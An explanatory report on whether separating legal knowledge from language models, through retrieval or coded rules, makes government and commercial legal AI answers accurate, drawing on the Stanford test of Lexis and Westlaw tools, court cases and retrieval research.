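# Whether separating legal knowledge from language models makes government AI faithful

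## What is being separated, and what is a faithful answer?

Separating legal knowledge from a language model, in an AI system that answers legal questions, means keeping the law outside the model, either as a collection of texts or as rules that a computer can run, and using the model only to find, explain or apply it. Legal publishers sell research tools of this kind to lawyers, and governments now offer them to citizens and officials. In Britain, GOV.UK Chat uses the pages of the government's website to answer questions. According to the OECD's register of AI policies, a Turkish ministry gives its staff an assistant that searches official legislation and attaches the relevant provisions to each response. The Canadian Legal Information Institute's new search assistant draws its answers exclusively from the institute's own database "to prevent hallucinations", according to Canadian Lawyer's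 *Canadian Legal Information Institute unveils AI-powered search assistant CanLII Search+*.

The builders expect that separating legal knowledge from the language model will make the answers accurate. Whether it does depends on how much of that knowledge they have moved out of the model and on what an answer must match to count as accurate.

### Why a language model can state law that does not exist

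A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, from which it learns the regularities of language and a good deal about the world. The information it can state without looking anything up is called its internal knowledge. The model does not store this knowledge as a separate record for each statute. When a user asks for a benefit's income limit, the model composes a likely answer, and a wrong figure is worded as confidently as a right one.

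Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain these errors statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proved that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns that make it easy to judge, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers argue that later training leaves much of the problem in place because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it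 gave three different wrong dates.

Law is full of facts that, like birthdays, have to be memorized or looked up, such as section numbers, thresholds, commencement dates and case names. Here, a hallucination is a false statement of law or fact, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. The best-known legal example is the New York lawyer who faced sanctions for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, recounts that episode and explains the appeal of giving a model the relevant legal text. A model that answers from internal knowledge is working closed-book. If the prompt includes the text of the relevant decision, the model is working open-book and no longer has to produce the year of an obscure case from memory.

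### Two ways of keeping the law outside

We can compare the designs using an invented benefit. Section 4 of a Heating Grant Act gives a grant to households with an income below €1,500 a month. Section 5 raises the limit to €1,900 for households with a child under five. Mira earns €1,600 a month, has a four-year-old, and asks a government assistant whether she can get the grant.

In the first design, text separation, the assistant has a corpus, a collection of documents it may use, which here contains the act and the official guidance. A search step compares Mira's question with the passages in the corpus and selects a few, including sections 4 and 5 if the search works well. The system adds these passages to the prompt with her question. The model then writes that she qualifies because the limit for a household with a child under five is €1,900, and links to section 5. The usual form of this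 design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Only the text of the law is kept outside the model, which still reads the passages, chooses between the two limits, compares the limit with Mira's income and words the answer.

GOV.UK Chat works in this way. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, the corpus held about 100,000 pages, split into some 700,000 pieces. In the record's description, the system also "requests" that the model ignore its previous training data. This is an instruction in a prompt and does not remove the model's internal knowledge, which remains available while it writes.

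In the second design, rule separation, someone must translate the act into executable rules, called an encoding, before Mira writes in. Under these rules, a household qualifies if its income is below €1,500, or if it has a child under five and its income is below €1,900. The model turns Mira's message into facts (income 1,600, youngest child aged 4) and passes them to a rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from coded rules and supplied facts and gives the same result each time. The engine returns "qualifies" under the second condition, and the model puts this result into a sentence. Systems that combine a language model with a rule engine in this way are hybrid systems. The legal expert systems of earlier decades also ran on coded rules, but without a language model.

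*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) sets out the division of labour as a general principle. The model handles language and ambiguity, and the rules handle whatever an organisation must guarantee, audit or explain. In this scheme, a fact that the model has read in a document is only a proposal until a rule accepts it. Acceptance depends on evidence that a program can check, such as a quotation that occurs word for word in the document, and never on the model's confidence.

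A Danish research project is applying the design to supplementary grants for students with disabilities. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes one step that the team has coded from the 21-page guideline. The agency may ask an applicant for more information and must then set a deadline. If the applicant neither replies nor asks for an extension, the agency decides on the available information, which often means a rejection. This rule is on page 14, where a citizen could easily miss it. The coded version tracks which steps have happened and which are due, and citizens access that record by conversing with the language model.

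### The claim and the promises behind it

The case for separation is good. When parliament changes an income limit, the agency can replace a document or edit a rule without retraining a model. At GOV.UK, the publishing software automatically sends each new or updated page to the chatbot's search index. Citizens, officials and courts can check every answer against the passage or rule it came from. And because the prompt or the rules engine supplies the law, the model doesn't have to invent anything.

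Legal publishers made this claim more boldly in 2023 and 2024, in statements that Magesh and colleagues collected. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations and answers "grounded in the closed universe of authoritative content". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts, because controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". None of the companies published evidence for these statements. The tools that the researchers tested in spring 2024 hallucinated on roughly a sixth to a third of queries.

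The wording has since become more careful. When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, it said "our promise is not perfection", though it still promised linked citations. In *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web*, written for Thomson Reuters, McConnell describes a "dramatically lower risk" and attributes the original problem to the open web's noisy data rather than to the model. The British government both promises reliability and warns of errors. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, quotes the launch promise of "instant, clear and reliable answers drawn from official government information". The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), says that the tool only uses GOV.UK guidance, but warns on the same screen that it can hallucinate and that users should double-check its answers.

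Advocates of rule separation claim that it eliminates hallucination. Chalkidis and colleagues write that the output of such a system is "not a hallucination, but a natural language description of a valid logical proof". *Al-Ghasali* (2026) presents a framework that derives rulings of Islamic law from coded rules and uses a language model alongside them. In a section heading, it claims to guarantee the "absolute absence" of hallucination. That guarantee depends largely on how the paper defines a factual hallucination, which is a legal proposition that does not follow from the rule program or from the record of its run. If a programmer had typed the wrong limit into the encoding of Mira's grant, the assistant could repeat that limit to every applicant without hallucinating in this sense.

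Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) draw a more useful distinction in *Confidently Wrong*, although they are describing their own company's product. Their engine guarantees that the coded rules are executed correctly, but not that the system found all the relevant law or that the rules match it. In their words, wrongly coded rules produce "incorrect but deterministic results".

### Faithful to the source, to the law and to the case

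These guarantees concern different things, so this report distinguishes three standards of faithfulness. An answer is faithful to the source if it states what the cited passage states. It is faithful to the law if it states the law in force for the right place and date. It is faithful to the case if it applies that law correctly to the person's actual facts.

Suppose the assistant tells Mira that section 5 sets a limit of €1,900 for households with a child under six. Section 5 exists, but the assistant misstates what it says, so the answer is not faithful to the source. The error is hard to notice because Mira's result is still correct, but the parent of a five-year-old would get a wrong result.

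Now suppose parliament lowered the limit to €1,550 in January, but the corpus still contains the old text and the assistant quotes section 5 from it word for word. The answer is faithful to the source but misstates the law. A rule engine with the old figure makes the same mistake for everyone.

Finally, suppose the corpus and the encoding are up to date and the limit is still €1,900. The act counts household income, but Mira gave only her own salary of €1,600. Her partner earns another €700, which puts the household over the limit. The assistant states the law correctly but reaches the wrong result for her. A hybrid system has some advantage here, because the coded rule has an input for household income and the system can ask for it. It still relies on the model to recognise that "I earn 1,600" does not state the household's income.

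An answer can also fail the first standard and pass the others. For example, the model may produce the correct limit from internal knowledge but link to an unrelated page.

Researchers measure the first standard on its own. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the grader judges whether the legal text shown to the model fully supports an answer, partly supports it, fails to support it or contradicts it. The grader may not consult the authoritative answer or use outside legal knowledge. This is a sensible way to isolate support from the supplied text, but an answer that accurately repeats repealed law from that text would earn the top mark.

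Even this narrow standard leaves room for dispute. In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) re-examined contract passages for which legally trained annotators had judged whether a given statement followed. They applied a strict logical test, under which a statement follows only if accepting the passage and denying the statement would be contradictory. A substantial proportion of the labels changed, mostly from "follows" to "neither follows nor conflicts". The annotators had filled gaps with background knowledge, as lawyers do, rather than made mistakes. If the assistant tells a foster parent that "a household with a child under five" in section 5 covers a foster child, a lawyer may find that a fair reading, but under the strict test the section does not settle whether a foster child counts.

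### Correct, grounded, or merely real

Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers from commercial tools on two dimensions, using labels that human graders could apply. The first is correctness. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant, incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information, and a refusal if the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant. The second is groundedness, which applies only to correct answers. A correct answer is grounded if it supports its key propositions with valid references to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if it gives no references for them, and misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply.

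| Label | Example answer | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right | Accurate |
| Correct but ungrounded | Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Correct but misgrounded | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | No such right exists in the United States | Hallucinated |
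| Refusal | The tool cannot answer and suggests another query | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists usually do, for whom it means only that an answer agrees with the documents the search step supplied. If the search returns a decision from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, Magesh and colleagues call the answer misgrounded, though a computer scientist may call it grounded. They use "correct" more leniently than the word suggests, to include answers that are true but partial. An assistant that told Mira only that households below €1,500 qualify would be counted as correct, and she might never apply. They do not count refusals as hallucinations, which matters for any system whose builders prefer abstention (refusing to answer without adequate support) to guessing.

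The typology also shows how little a promise about citations can guarantee. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. Asked about abortion law, the same tool presented the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. It linked to a different decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was real, had not been overturned, and described *Casey*. LexisNexis's own citation checker marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol.

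Both answers had "hallucination-free" citations, meaning only that the linked documents existed. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that definition. Wang and Gilpin consider invented references a largely tractable problem because a program can look up whether a document exists. For the answer to be right, the document must also contain the proposition as the court's own ruling, not as one party's argument. It must still be good law, apply in the relevant jurisdiction and bear on the question. Someone has to read the document to check these things. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the same research, suggests that a real citation that doesn't support the claim may do more harm than an invented case, because readers are more likely to trust it.

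A supporting citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage. *LabourCrew* (2026), a paper on a research system for labour law, cites findings by Wallat and colleagues that models often form an assertion first and attach a source afterwards. A rule engine has an advantage here because the rules in its trace are the ones that produced the result. However, the trace covers only the coded rules. It can show Mira that the second branch of the coded rule applied to her, but she would have to read the act to learn whether that branch matches section 5.

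## How often do curated legal research tools err?

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put the same 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4, a general language model made by OpenAI. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions and GPT-4 on 43%. The tools' two publishers have since released successors, which may do better.

### How the Stanford test worked

Two of the three tools search large collections of primary law. Lexis+ AI has access to everything LexisNexis holds, including cases, codes, agency decisions and treatises. AI-Assisted Research has the same access to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's rival database. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, is also a Thomson Reuters product, but it searches only about 90,000 practice guides, checklists and similar resources that the company's lawyers have written. GPT-4 received no documents. The researchers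 told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

The researchers preregistered the questions by depositing them in a public registry before running the test, so they could not later keep only the ones on which the tools did badly. They had tried one question beforehand, and they slightly reworded fifteen afterwards, for instance to make clear that "the Southern District of Indiana" meant the federal court. Without those fifteen, the tools' hallucination rates fall by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four.

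The questions fell into four groups. Eighty were general research questions, including practice questions for the bar exam, requests to state a well-known rule, and questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, including questions about disagreements among the federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, and the local rules of a particular court. Twenty-two rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The remaining thirty were factual questions about a decision's year, author or correct citation.

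Because the publishers restrict automated access, the researchers pasted every question by hand into a new conversation in each tool. They also graded the answers by hand, using the labels described in the previous section. A fourth person, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them. That is good agreement for legal work, but two trained readers still differed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between tools is weak evidence of a real difference.

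An answer counted as incorrect if it contained even one false statement, whether or not that statement mattered to the question. The rates therefore give the share of answers with at least one error, which is much higher than the share of statements that are wrong.

### What the tools got right

The table below adds up the counts the researchers published for each type of question. The last column gives the hallucinated share of responses, excluding incomplete ones (refusals and answers without supporting citations).

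| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI did best by a wide margin. With 202 questions, chance could shift its hallucination rate by about five percentage points either way and Westlaw's by six or seven, which is too little to explain the difference between them.

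Ask Practical Law AI has the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but its rate is low because it left most questions without a usable answer. When it did answer, it was wrong nearly half the time, about as often as GPT-4. A low hallucination rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of questions a tool answers, since an agency could bring its chatbot's rate down to zero by having it refuse every question.

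Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 but also gave fewer accurate answers, 85 compared with 98, a difference small enough to be chance. Still, access to one of the largest legal databases in the world did not make the tool right more often than GPT-4, a general model working from internal knowledge. The researchers suggest that length is part of the explanation. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law. A longer answer has more places to go wrong and takes a lawyer longer to check.

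### Where retrieval helped

The hallucinations were spread unevenly over the four groups.

| Group (number of questions) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) | 34 (43%) |
| Place or time (70) | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 18 (26%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise (22) | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| Factual recall (30) | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 4 (13%) | 17 (57%) |

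Retrieval made the largest difference on questions of factual recall, such as who wrote an obscure decision. Facts like these are arbitrary, as are the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination. GPT-4 got 17 of these 30 questions wrong, and Lexis+ AI got one wrong. But Lexis+ AI gave a complete and correct answer to half of them, and Westlaw's tool did so for two. On these questions the tools mostly replaced wrong answers with incomplete ones. That helps, since a lawyer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but the improvement is smaller than the hallucination rates suggest.

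Documents should also help with recent changes in the law, because a model's training data may predate the change. Of eleven such questions in the test, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine, Westlaw's tool on six and Lexis+ AI on three. Agencies get questions like these from the public when their rules have just changed. On nineteen questions about disagreements between appeals courts, GPT-4 hallucinated on twelve, Westlaw's tool on six and Lexis+ AI on three. Even Lexis+ AI, the best of the three, therefore hallucinated on six of the thirty questions in the two groups.

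The pattern was different on familiar law. On twenty questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright, GPT-4 hallucinated on one, Lexis+ AI on none, and Westlaw's tool on nine. On thirty questions adapted from Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI each hallucinated on seven and Westlaw's tool on fourteen. The researchers warn that these subgroups are too small for reliable statistics. Still, the large gap between nine and one suggests that a retrieval tool can do worse than a model alone on questions whose answers appear many times in the model's training data.

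GPT-4 also did well on questions with false premises, hallucinating on two of 22, fewer than either of the large research tools. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake, though the researchers had expected chat systems to go along with it.

### What the publishers objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI but did not test Westlaw's tool. Critics called the comparison unfair. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the promise the researchers had quoted against Thomson Reuters, of hallucinations reduced "to nearly zero", was about Westlaw's tool. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, gave that tool one of the study's example questions, which wrongly assumes that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex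 marriage decision. It corrected the mistake, which Ask Practical Law AI had accepted. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law.

Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Lambert saw nothing sinister in the refusals. He wrote in *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (3 Geeks and Law Blog, 2024) that the company had not released the tool to any academic institution.

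Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran the questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May. The tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the product "did not fare well". The critics had been right about the flaw in the first version, but the corrected study found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often than any other commercial tool tested.

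LexisNexis both promoted and disputed the research. Its page *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised its lead over Thomson Reuters in the study's first version. But its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own data showed a much lower rate of hallucination and that the researchers had defined the term more broadly than usual. He added that an improved version of the tool had come out in late April, after the tests. The researchers accept this and say that their results do not cover that version. They had noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing even during the tests.

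The most substantial objection came from Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, who wrote for Thomson Reuters that the test included types of question the company's customers rarely or never ask. His team had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions and found it about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements.

Hallucination rates for Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI rise slightly when two groups of unusual Stanford questions are left out. One group contains false premises, such as a question about stolen sunlight, which few paying customers would ask. The other tests factual recall, such as the year of a decision, which a lawyer can find by opening the decision. On the remaining 150 questions, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 56, or 37%, and Lexis+ AI's rate rises from 17% to 19%.

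The remaining questions are still harder than average. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose bar exam problems, appellate issues and unsettled points because lawyers most need research on such questions. They acknowledge that their figures do not estimate how often the tools err in daily use, which only the publishers could measure. A hard test suits their aim, which was to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the publishers advertised.

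Dahn's own figure, an accuracy of about 90% on ordinary questions, also means that about one answer in ten contains an error. Thomson Reuters has not published the questions or the grading behind the figure, so nobody outside the company can check it. The company had already warned users on the tool's opening page that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". The executive who spoke of "nearly zero" hallucinations seems to have meant only fabrications, and went on to say that users would not often see a made-up case name or statute. In Dahn (2024), *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, the company proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. The Stanford rates combine every kind of false statement, so they do not refute the "nearly zero" claim in that narrow sense.

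Although Lambert had led the criticism of the first version, he told Artificial Lawyer that the publishers had over-promised and that retrieval would get the products only "part of the way there".

### What researchers have measured since

An equally thorough test of the current Westlaw and LexisNexis products is hard to find. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, recommends reading the Stanford study with caution because the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and the August 2025 version of Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. It also quotes a legal blog's complaint that the publishers disputed the study's method and pointed to internal data instead of publishing independent tests.

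Vaquill's *Lexis+ AI vs Westlaw AI* reports finding no independent retest that Lexis or Westlaw had commissioned. Vaquill sells a competing product, so its claims warrant some caution. In another comparison, Vaquill writes that Westlaw declined to join a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI and that Lexis withdrew. If so, two of the largest legal publishers passed up a chance to replace the 2024 figures with better ones.

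The best newer evidence concerns a different tool and a different question. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, describes the first randomised controlled trial in legal work of retrieval and of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the researchers recruited 127 law students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota and gave each of them six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two randomly chosen tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool from the company vLex that retrieves source material. A law journal later published the trial, and Clio, the company that now sells Vincent, gives the number of students in that version as 137 on its page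 *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*.

Both tools, Vincent and o1-preview, improved the quality of the students' work and saved a good deal of time. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five of the tasks. It also reports that work done with Vincent contained hallucinations at roughly the same rate as work done without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones even as it deepened the analysis. vLex, which makes Vincent, made a stronger claim about hallucinations in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), saying that Vincent produced "even fewer than humans". "Roughly the same" is the safer reading, because a small difference in a rare event could easily be due to chance and vLex was promoting its product.

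This result is much more favourable than Stanford's, but the two studies measured different things. Magesh and colleagues graded the tools' answers, while Schwarcz and colleagues graded the students' finished work, from which the students could have removed any mistakes they noticed. The tasks also differed, and a tool has fewer chances to misstate a precedent when drafting a contract than when answering a question about precedent. Unlike the Stanford study, the trial also included a comparison with work done without AI. People make false statements about the law on their own, and an employer deciding whether to buy a tool will want to know whether it adds to them.

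The trial cannot show how much of Vincent's advantage over o1-preview is due to retrieval, because the tools also differ in other ways. Vincent is a finished legal product, while o1-preview is a general model. A third group of students using o1-preview with the same legal documents would have isolated the effect of retrieval. The trial also used 2024 versions of both tools.

### Errors that reached the courts

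Courts have now seen many filings that cite invented authorities, too many to list according to LLRX. Cases such as that of the New York lawyer who relied on ChatGPT are not evidence about curated tools, because ChatGPT is a general chatbot. A case counts against separating legal text from the language model only if the false statement came from a tool that was supposed to draw on a legal collection.

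The clearest example is *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing his client's sentence. His staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, to produce a first draft, and he then worked on the file for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that all the cited authorities were genuine, but three direct quotations did not appear in them or, as far as the court could tell, anywhere else.

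The brief also misrepresented two precedents. It claimed that the court had reversed a harsher sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case that lacked evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he did. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

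The opinion does not reproduce CoCounsel's original draft, so the attribution depends on the lawyer's admission and the file name. If the attribution is right, the errors are the kind Magesh and colleagues had warned about, in which a tool cites a real case but misstates its contents. The judges cited their study as a reason for care with tools from trusted providers, and held that the existence of the cited cases "does not absolve" the lawyer.

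A second incident is harder to classify. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Los Angeles lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, whose lawyers admitted in August 2026 that seven non-existent decisions appeared across eight of their filings. The lawyer responsible had used Irys, a platform made for legal work, and wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations automatically. Irys's documentation describes a search of CourtListener, a database of court decisions, and a separate function for checking citations. Brinsa could not establish which features the lawyer had used or even had available. The false cases may have come from a model working without any retrieved documents, in which case the failure was a misunderstanding of the product.

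Court records cannot show how often these tools err, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with them, and an error becomes public only if a judge or an opponent notices it. Invented cases are also easier to notice than real cases cited for the wrong holding, so court records probably underrepresent the errors that retrieval tools tend to make.

### How much of the reduction is due to retrieval

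Westlaw's tool allows the closest comparison with GPT-4 because it appears to run on that model. With Westlaw's documents, the tool hallucinated on 66 questions, about a quarter fewer than the 87 for GPT-4 alone. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 34, about 60% fewer than GPT-4, but LexisNexis publishes too little about its system to show whether the documents, the model or the additional checks account for the difference.

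Both comparisons probably overstate the benefit of retrieval somewhat. The tools left more questions unanswered or without citations, and the instruction not to hedge may have led GPT-4 to guess where it would otherwise have expressed doubt. For models of the same generation, retrieval reduced false answers, but by amounts that varied greatly between products. Even in the better of the two large research tools, one answer in six contained a false statement or a citation that did not support its claim.

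## Why do errors survive when the documents are right?

A correct document helps only if the system finds the right part of it and the model reports that part accurately. A retrieval system cuts the documents into passages, searches them, picks a few and gives them to the model, and it can lose or distort the law at every step. Commercial publishers disclose little about how their tools do this. *Open French Law RAG*, by Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti, describes a system that Harvard's Library Innovation Lab built in the open.

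The system dates from autumn 2023, and developers have since improved most of its parts, but the usual sequence of steps is still the same. Its corpus held 841,761 French legal texts, all in force. The team put ten questions, such as who must pay when wild boar damage a maize field, to two language models in English and in French. The search supplied four passages for each of the 40 answers written with retrieval, and 114 of these 160 passages were irrelevant. A request for the principles of environmental law returned provisions on education, wine, an exam for the forensic police and the calendar for master's applications, although the answer is in the Environmental Charter and the Environmental Code.

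### Cutting the law into passages

The system first splits long documents into passages, called chunks, because the program that compares texts accepts only a limited length. In the French system the limit was 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most French articles are shorter than that, but contracts and court decisions are usually much longer.

Splitting a document for search can separate a rule from the words that limit it. Suppose section 2 of the Heating Grant Act defines "income" as the income of the whole household. If the search returns section 5 without section 2, the retrieved text gives the correct limit but not whose income counts. If it returns the general rule in section 4 without the exception in section 5, Mira is told that she earns too much. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes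 the same problem in privacy policies, where an exception may depend on a definition that appears much earlier.

A passage taken out of its document can also lose the information that identifies that document. Reuter and colleagues tested a standard retrieval system on 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from names, dates and a few other details. More than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. The researchers then had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters and attached the summary to every passage from that document. The system chose the wrong document less often on all four collections they tested, but such errors remained common among the non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. Summaries that legal experts had designed to pick out distinguishing details worked less well than general ones.

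Longer passages keep more context together. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested passage lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian court decisions and found that longer ones generally did better. *StrucChunk* (2026) argues for splitting statutes by section and subsection. Some current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a builder could put a whole act in the prompt and keep every definition with its rule. A country's entire legislation would still not fit, so the system would first have to find the right act.

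### Ranking by similarity

An embedding model, a program trained to represent texts of similar meaning by similar numbers, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It does the same with the question. The system usually compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so a vector doesn't score higher just for being long. A score near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and the system keeps the passages with the highest scores.

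An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the weakness. Suppose Mira's question is (1, 2), the current section 5 is (2, 3), and a repealed version, which differs only in the income limit, is (2, 3.1). The current text scores 0.992 and the repealed text scores 0.994, so the repealed text ranks first. The formula does not take the date of repeal into account.

The score is also a poor measure of whether two texts raise the same legal issue. In one of Zhao and colleagues' questions, a user asks what happens to an ex-partner who keeps entering the user's home. Two systems returned a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both texts concern an unwelcome entry into a home, but the roles and the law are different. Magesh and colleagues saw similar failures in the commercial tools. A bar exam question asked whether a court should grant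 an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence. The tool would have had to identify the legal issue first, as a lawyer does, to search well.

Citizens are at a disadvantage when a system searches legal documents because they rarely use the law's vocabulary. When Zhao and colleagues used vector search without refinements, it always ranked documents better for questions written like a lawyer's than for questions written like a layperson's. They tested two refinements. In re-ranking, the system retrieves more passages than it needs, and a second model rescores each one by reading it together with the question. In repeated search, a language model drafts an answer and the system searches again using the draft. Repeated search narrowed the gap between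 lay and expert questions, probably because the drafts contained legal terms that the lay questions lacked.

The best combination found 46% of the relevant decisions among its first ten results, compared with 19% for a keyword search. Most of that gain came from using vectors, since plain vector search was only slightly behind on average. Re-ranking did not help every embedding model. A missed decision does not always harm the answer, because several decisions may support the same point.

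### Similar wording, wrong law

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) prepared 312 questions on German law whose answers depend on the date of the facts, because the statutes have changed. In one, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. The objection is valid because the German Civil Code has accepted such emails since 1 January 2025. Before then, it would have needed a signature. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but it would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

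Models working from internal knowledge did badly on the recent amendments. Web search helped only sometimes, and it favoured new versions of the law even when an old one applied. The most effective remedy was a metadata filter, which excludes texts before ranking based on stored information such as their dates of validity. The system extracted the date of the facts from the question and searched only the versions in force on that date. This substantially improved answers to all types of question. It works only if the system identifies the right date and the corpus records when each version applied.

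Without such a filter, re-ranking can make the results worse. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. The re-ranking models moved passages with recent dates up the list. That preference would help the tenant but harm the driver.

Jurisdiction can work as a filter too. Zhao and colleagues named the user's province at the start of the question, which in a vector search only shifts the question's vector. A filter would remove other provinces' decisions, but it could remove too much, because courts sometimes find decisions from elsewhere persuasive. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) concludes that better embedding models will not be enough, and that a search must treat validity, structure and origin as explicit conditions.

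Overruled precedents are harder to exclude. A decision has no expiry date, and other decisions go on quoting it. To catch outdated authority, lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Lexis+ AI still presented the overruled abortion test from *Casey* as current law. LexisNexis's citator did not prevent the error because the tool had taken the test from *Reynolds*, which was still good law. The system would have had to check both the decision the passage came from and every authority the passage relied on.

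Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about abortion law for a different reason. Its search found the right material, but the model still stated the old test. All three articles it cited discussed the overruling of *Casey*, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

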